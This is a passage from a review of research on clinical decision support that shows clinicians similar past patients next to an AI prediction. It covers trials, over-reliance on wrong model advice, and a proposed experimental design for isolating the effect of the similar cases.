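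The researchers observed no influence from features that the patient shared with the neighbours. This is a concern for designers because many displays, including Hou and Wang's, highlight these features. Unusual features had more effect. For a woman in her sixties, one display flagged a history of heart-valve disease, although her latest heart scan showed none. Four of the five doctors who saw this looked for more evidence and decided that her heart could tolerate more fluid. None of the six doctors without a display gave her more than a litre.

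Other doctors doubted their own plans after learning that few neighbours had received the same treatment. Sivaraman and colleagues saw this clearly in four cases. One doctor wanted to stop fluids and give diuretics, then checked the display and said that "pretty much nobody did that." When the neighbours' treatments or outcomes did not clearly favour one option, some doctors felt reassured that several choices were reasonable.

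Some of the displays' influence on doctors may have had little to do with patient similarity. All the displays for a man in his seventies mentioned diuretics in some way, and 12 of the 19 doctors who saw a display considered giving him diuretics, compared with one of the six who saw none. A simple reminder that diuretics were an option might have had the same effect.

The 100 neighbours could also be too few to compare treatments. The interactive displays gave no recommendation when fewer than ten of them had received the treatment a doctor was considering. One doctor thought such a display could have been the most useful of all, but it "never really provided an answer". The researchers had picked patients whom the model rated as unusual, which probably made close matches scarcer. That choice also makes peer behaviour a weaker guide, since a treatment that few neighbours received may still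 be right for an unusual patient.

Sivaraman and colleagues did not measure whether the decisions got better, and nobody knows for certain which treatment was best for these patients. One doctor chose diuretics because neighbours who received them had survived more often, a comparison that confounding can easily distort. The study shows how information about neighbours can change a doctor's reasoning, but some of those changes may have been for the worse.

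### When the prediction is wrong

Over-reliance means following a model when one's own judgment was better. Nicolson and colleagues define it by comparing errors. Suppose a sonographer first estimates 150 days, sees the model's estimate of 170, and changes her answer to 160. The weight she gave the advice is

(150 − 160) / (150 − 170) = 0.5

If the true age is 158 days, her first estimate was off by eight days and the model's by 12, so moving towards the model counts as over-reliance, even though her new answer is off by only two days. Studies therefore need to report the accuracy of final decisions as well as reliance. In Nicolson and colleagues' study, participants behaved appropriately by this definition for 66% of images with predictions alone and 69% with prototypes, with no clear difference between the two.

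The 2026 review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that wrong advice lowered clinicians' performance in nearly all the studies that tested it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

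Doctors who agree with a wrong suggestion aren't always over-relying on it, because some cases mislead both doctors and models. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) accounted for this by also generating suggestions for doctors who couldn't see them. Doctors who saw a wrong suggestion gave a matching first diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%), while those who didn't see it made the same kind of error in 19 of 47 (40%). The difference was not statistically significant, but the comparison suggests that much of the agreement would have occurred anyway.

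Explanations don't reliably protect clinicians from wrong advice. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, in which a biased model with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations did not help them recognise the bias. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), however, reports a study in which clinicians with explanations were better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. The review also found over-reliance in some studies, particularly when explanations seemed very reassuring or time was short.

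Expertise probably matters too. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments in which Xu and colleagues compared several kinds of explanation for diagnosing skin conditions. Lay people became more likely to follow the AI uncritically, while experienced doctors were better at resisting wrong advice.

Showing clinicians real outcomes may not be enough to correct a wrong prediction. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), physicians treated a series of fictional patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as more or less sensitive to a treatment. The physicians could see who recovered, and recovery did not depend on the classification. Most still judged the treatment more effective for the patients labelled as highly sensitive, even in a second experiment where it worked for nobody. These physicians saw outcomes one at a time, so a summary of similar patients' outcomes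 might work better.

Few of these experiments used past cases as explanations, and their results conflict. Sivaraman and colleagues compare two of them. Examples led to better decisions than highlighted features in a study of general-knowledge tasks by Valerie Chen and colleagues, but highlighted features did better in a study of chest X-rays by Prinster and colleagues. Chen's display showed several examples and whether the AI had been right about each, while Prinster's showed only one similar image. This extra information may explain the different results, which supports showing clinicians whether the model was right about similar patients.

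### A trial in physiotherapy

The strongest evidence from routine care comes from a trial of SupportPrim PT, the Norwegian system that retrieves successfully treated patients with similar pain problems. In *Personalised decision support in the management of patients with musculoskeletal pain*, Granviken, Meisingset and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 44 physiotherapists either to use the system alongside usual care or to give usual care alone. The trial included 724 patients, who reported after 12 weeks whether they had improved.

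| Outcome | With the system | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Felt improved overall | 165 of 298 (55.4%) | 176 of 321 (54.8%) |
| Clinically important gain in function | 173 of 290 (59.7%) | 218 of 310 (70.3%) |

The groups hardly differed in overall improvement, but function improved in fewer of the patients whose physiotherapists had the system. That difference was statistically significant but smaller than the 15% the researchers had set in advance as important. It may not mean that the system did harm, because patients and therapists knew which group they were in, and almost a fifth of the patients in the system group had no result for function. Still, the trial does not support the claim that the system helped.

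*AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* (2026), a review of 11 studies that includes this trial, notes that the physiotherapists with the system used more types of treatment. This change did not lead to better results for their patients.

Interviews with some of the participants suggest several reasons. Klevanger, Bones and colleagues (2026) spoke to ten physiotherapists and 11 patients for *Decision support in the management of musculoskeletal disorders*. The physiotherapists liked the profile of each patient's health, which covered matters such as sleep and mental distress. They made less use of the screen showing the three most similar patients with successful outcomes. Only two of the 11 patients had gone through that screen with their physiotherapist, although the designers meant patients and physiotherapists to look at it together.

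The physiotherapists mostly found that the similar patients confirmed their existing plans. They distrusted matches that looked poor, which they blamed on the small case base of 105 people, and often didn't show them to the patient. One physiotherapist had agreed with a patient on active exercises, then opened the screen and found similar patients who had received stretching and passive treatment. He preferred not to show the patient these results. The system retrieves only successful cases, so he couldn't check how many patients had received the same passive treatment without improving.

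This selective use makes the trial hard to interpret. A physiotherapist who shows the similar patients only when they agree with her gains authority but learns little from them. The trial also tested a whole package, including the health profile and general treatment advice, so it can't show what the similar patients contributed. The system recommends treatments instead of explaining a prediction, so the trial is only indirect evidence about clinical sequence predictors. A related Norwegian trial, *Personalized treatment for patients with musculoskeletal disorders in general practice* (ISRCTN), is even less relevant because it sorts patients into five types instead of retrieving individual patients.

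### A test that would isolate the effect

Sivaraman and colleagues suggest removing one piece of information at a time from the same system. For similar patients, a full experiment would need five versions of the display:

| The clinician sees | What the version is for |
|---|---|
| The patient's record only | Measures unaided performance |
| The record and the prediction | Shows what the prediction adds |
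| The same, with similar patients | Shows what the cases add to the prediction |
| The same, with random patients | Shows whether resemblance matters |
| The same, with misleading patients | Shows how much harm bad cases can do |

The random patients should have the same mix of outcomes as the similar ones. If four of the ten similar patients died, four of the ten random patients should also have died. Otherwise, clinicians might respond to a difference in the number of deaths rather than to the resemblance. This comparison works only if clinicians can read the records, because a summary such as "four of ten died" would be identical in both versions.

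The misleading patients should resemble the index patient but all have the outcome that the model wrongly predicts. Hou and Wang's search would produce such a set whenever its prediction was wrong, so this version tests a realistic failure. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) describes a similar test with another type of explanation. Clinicians chose insulin doses alone, then with the AI's dose, and finally with explanations that the researchers had made faulty by shuffling the features' contributions. The clinicians didn't know about the shuffling. That part of the study covered only ten cases. Tests of this kind should be run in simulation, where no real patient can be harmed.

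Each clinician should see every version but never the same patient twice. The researchers should randomise both the order of the versions and which patients appear in each. This would remove the practice effect that complicates Nicolson and colleagues' result. The clinicians should also see both right and wrong predictions without knowing which are which.

The results for right and wrong predictions have to stay separate, because cases could easily help with one and hurt with the other. If the model is right in a share *q* of patients, the overall effect of the cases is

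*effect* = *q* × (change when right) + (1 − *q*) × (change when wrong)

Suppose similar patients raise clinicians' accuracy by five points when the prediction is right and lower it by ten when the prediction is wrong. Clinicians would then gain 3.5 points overall with a model that is right 90% of the time, lose one point with a model that is right 60% of the time, and break even at two thirds. A hospital could use separate figures for right and wrong predictions to work out whether showing similar patients would help with its own model, though clinicians may also trust a model less once they have noticed many errors.

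The experiment would have to be much larger than the existing ones. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 40% to 30% on wrong predictions would take about 350 decisions per version, even if every decision were independent. If each clinician judged ten wrong predictions in every version, the experiment would need 35 clinicians. The EEG study had eight clinicians and the ultrasound study had ten.

Many clinical sequence predictors give a probability, which can't simply be right or wrong for one patient. The researchers could instead ask clinicians for risk estimates and score them against what happened, for example by the squared difference. If a patient survives, a 30% estimate of the risk of death would score 0.09, and an 80% estimate would score 0.64. Treatment decisions are harder to score because the outcome of the alternative is unknown, so a panel of experts would have to judge those decisions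 without seeing the display.

The software should also record whether clinicians open the similar patients' cases and how long they spend on them. If the cases have no effect, these records would help show whether clinicians read them and learned nothing or never opened them. A display that does well could then be tested in a trial during patient care, where half the clinicians see only the prediction and the other half also see similar patients, including those whose treatment failed.
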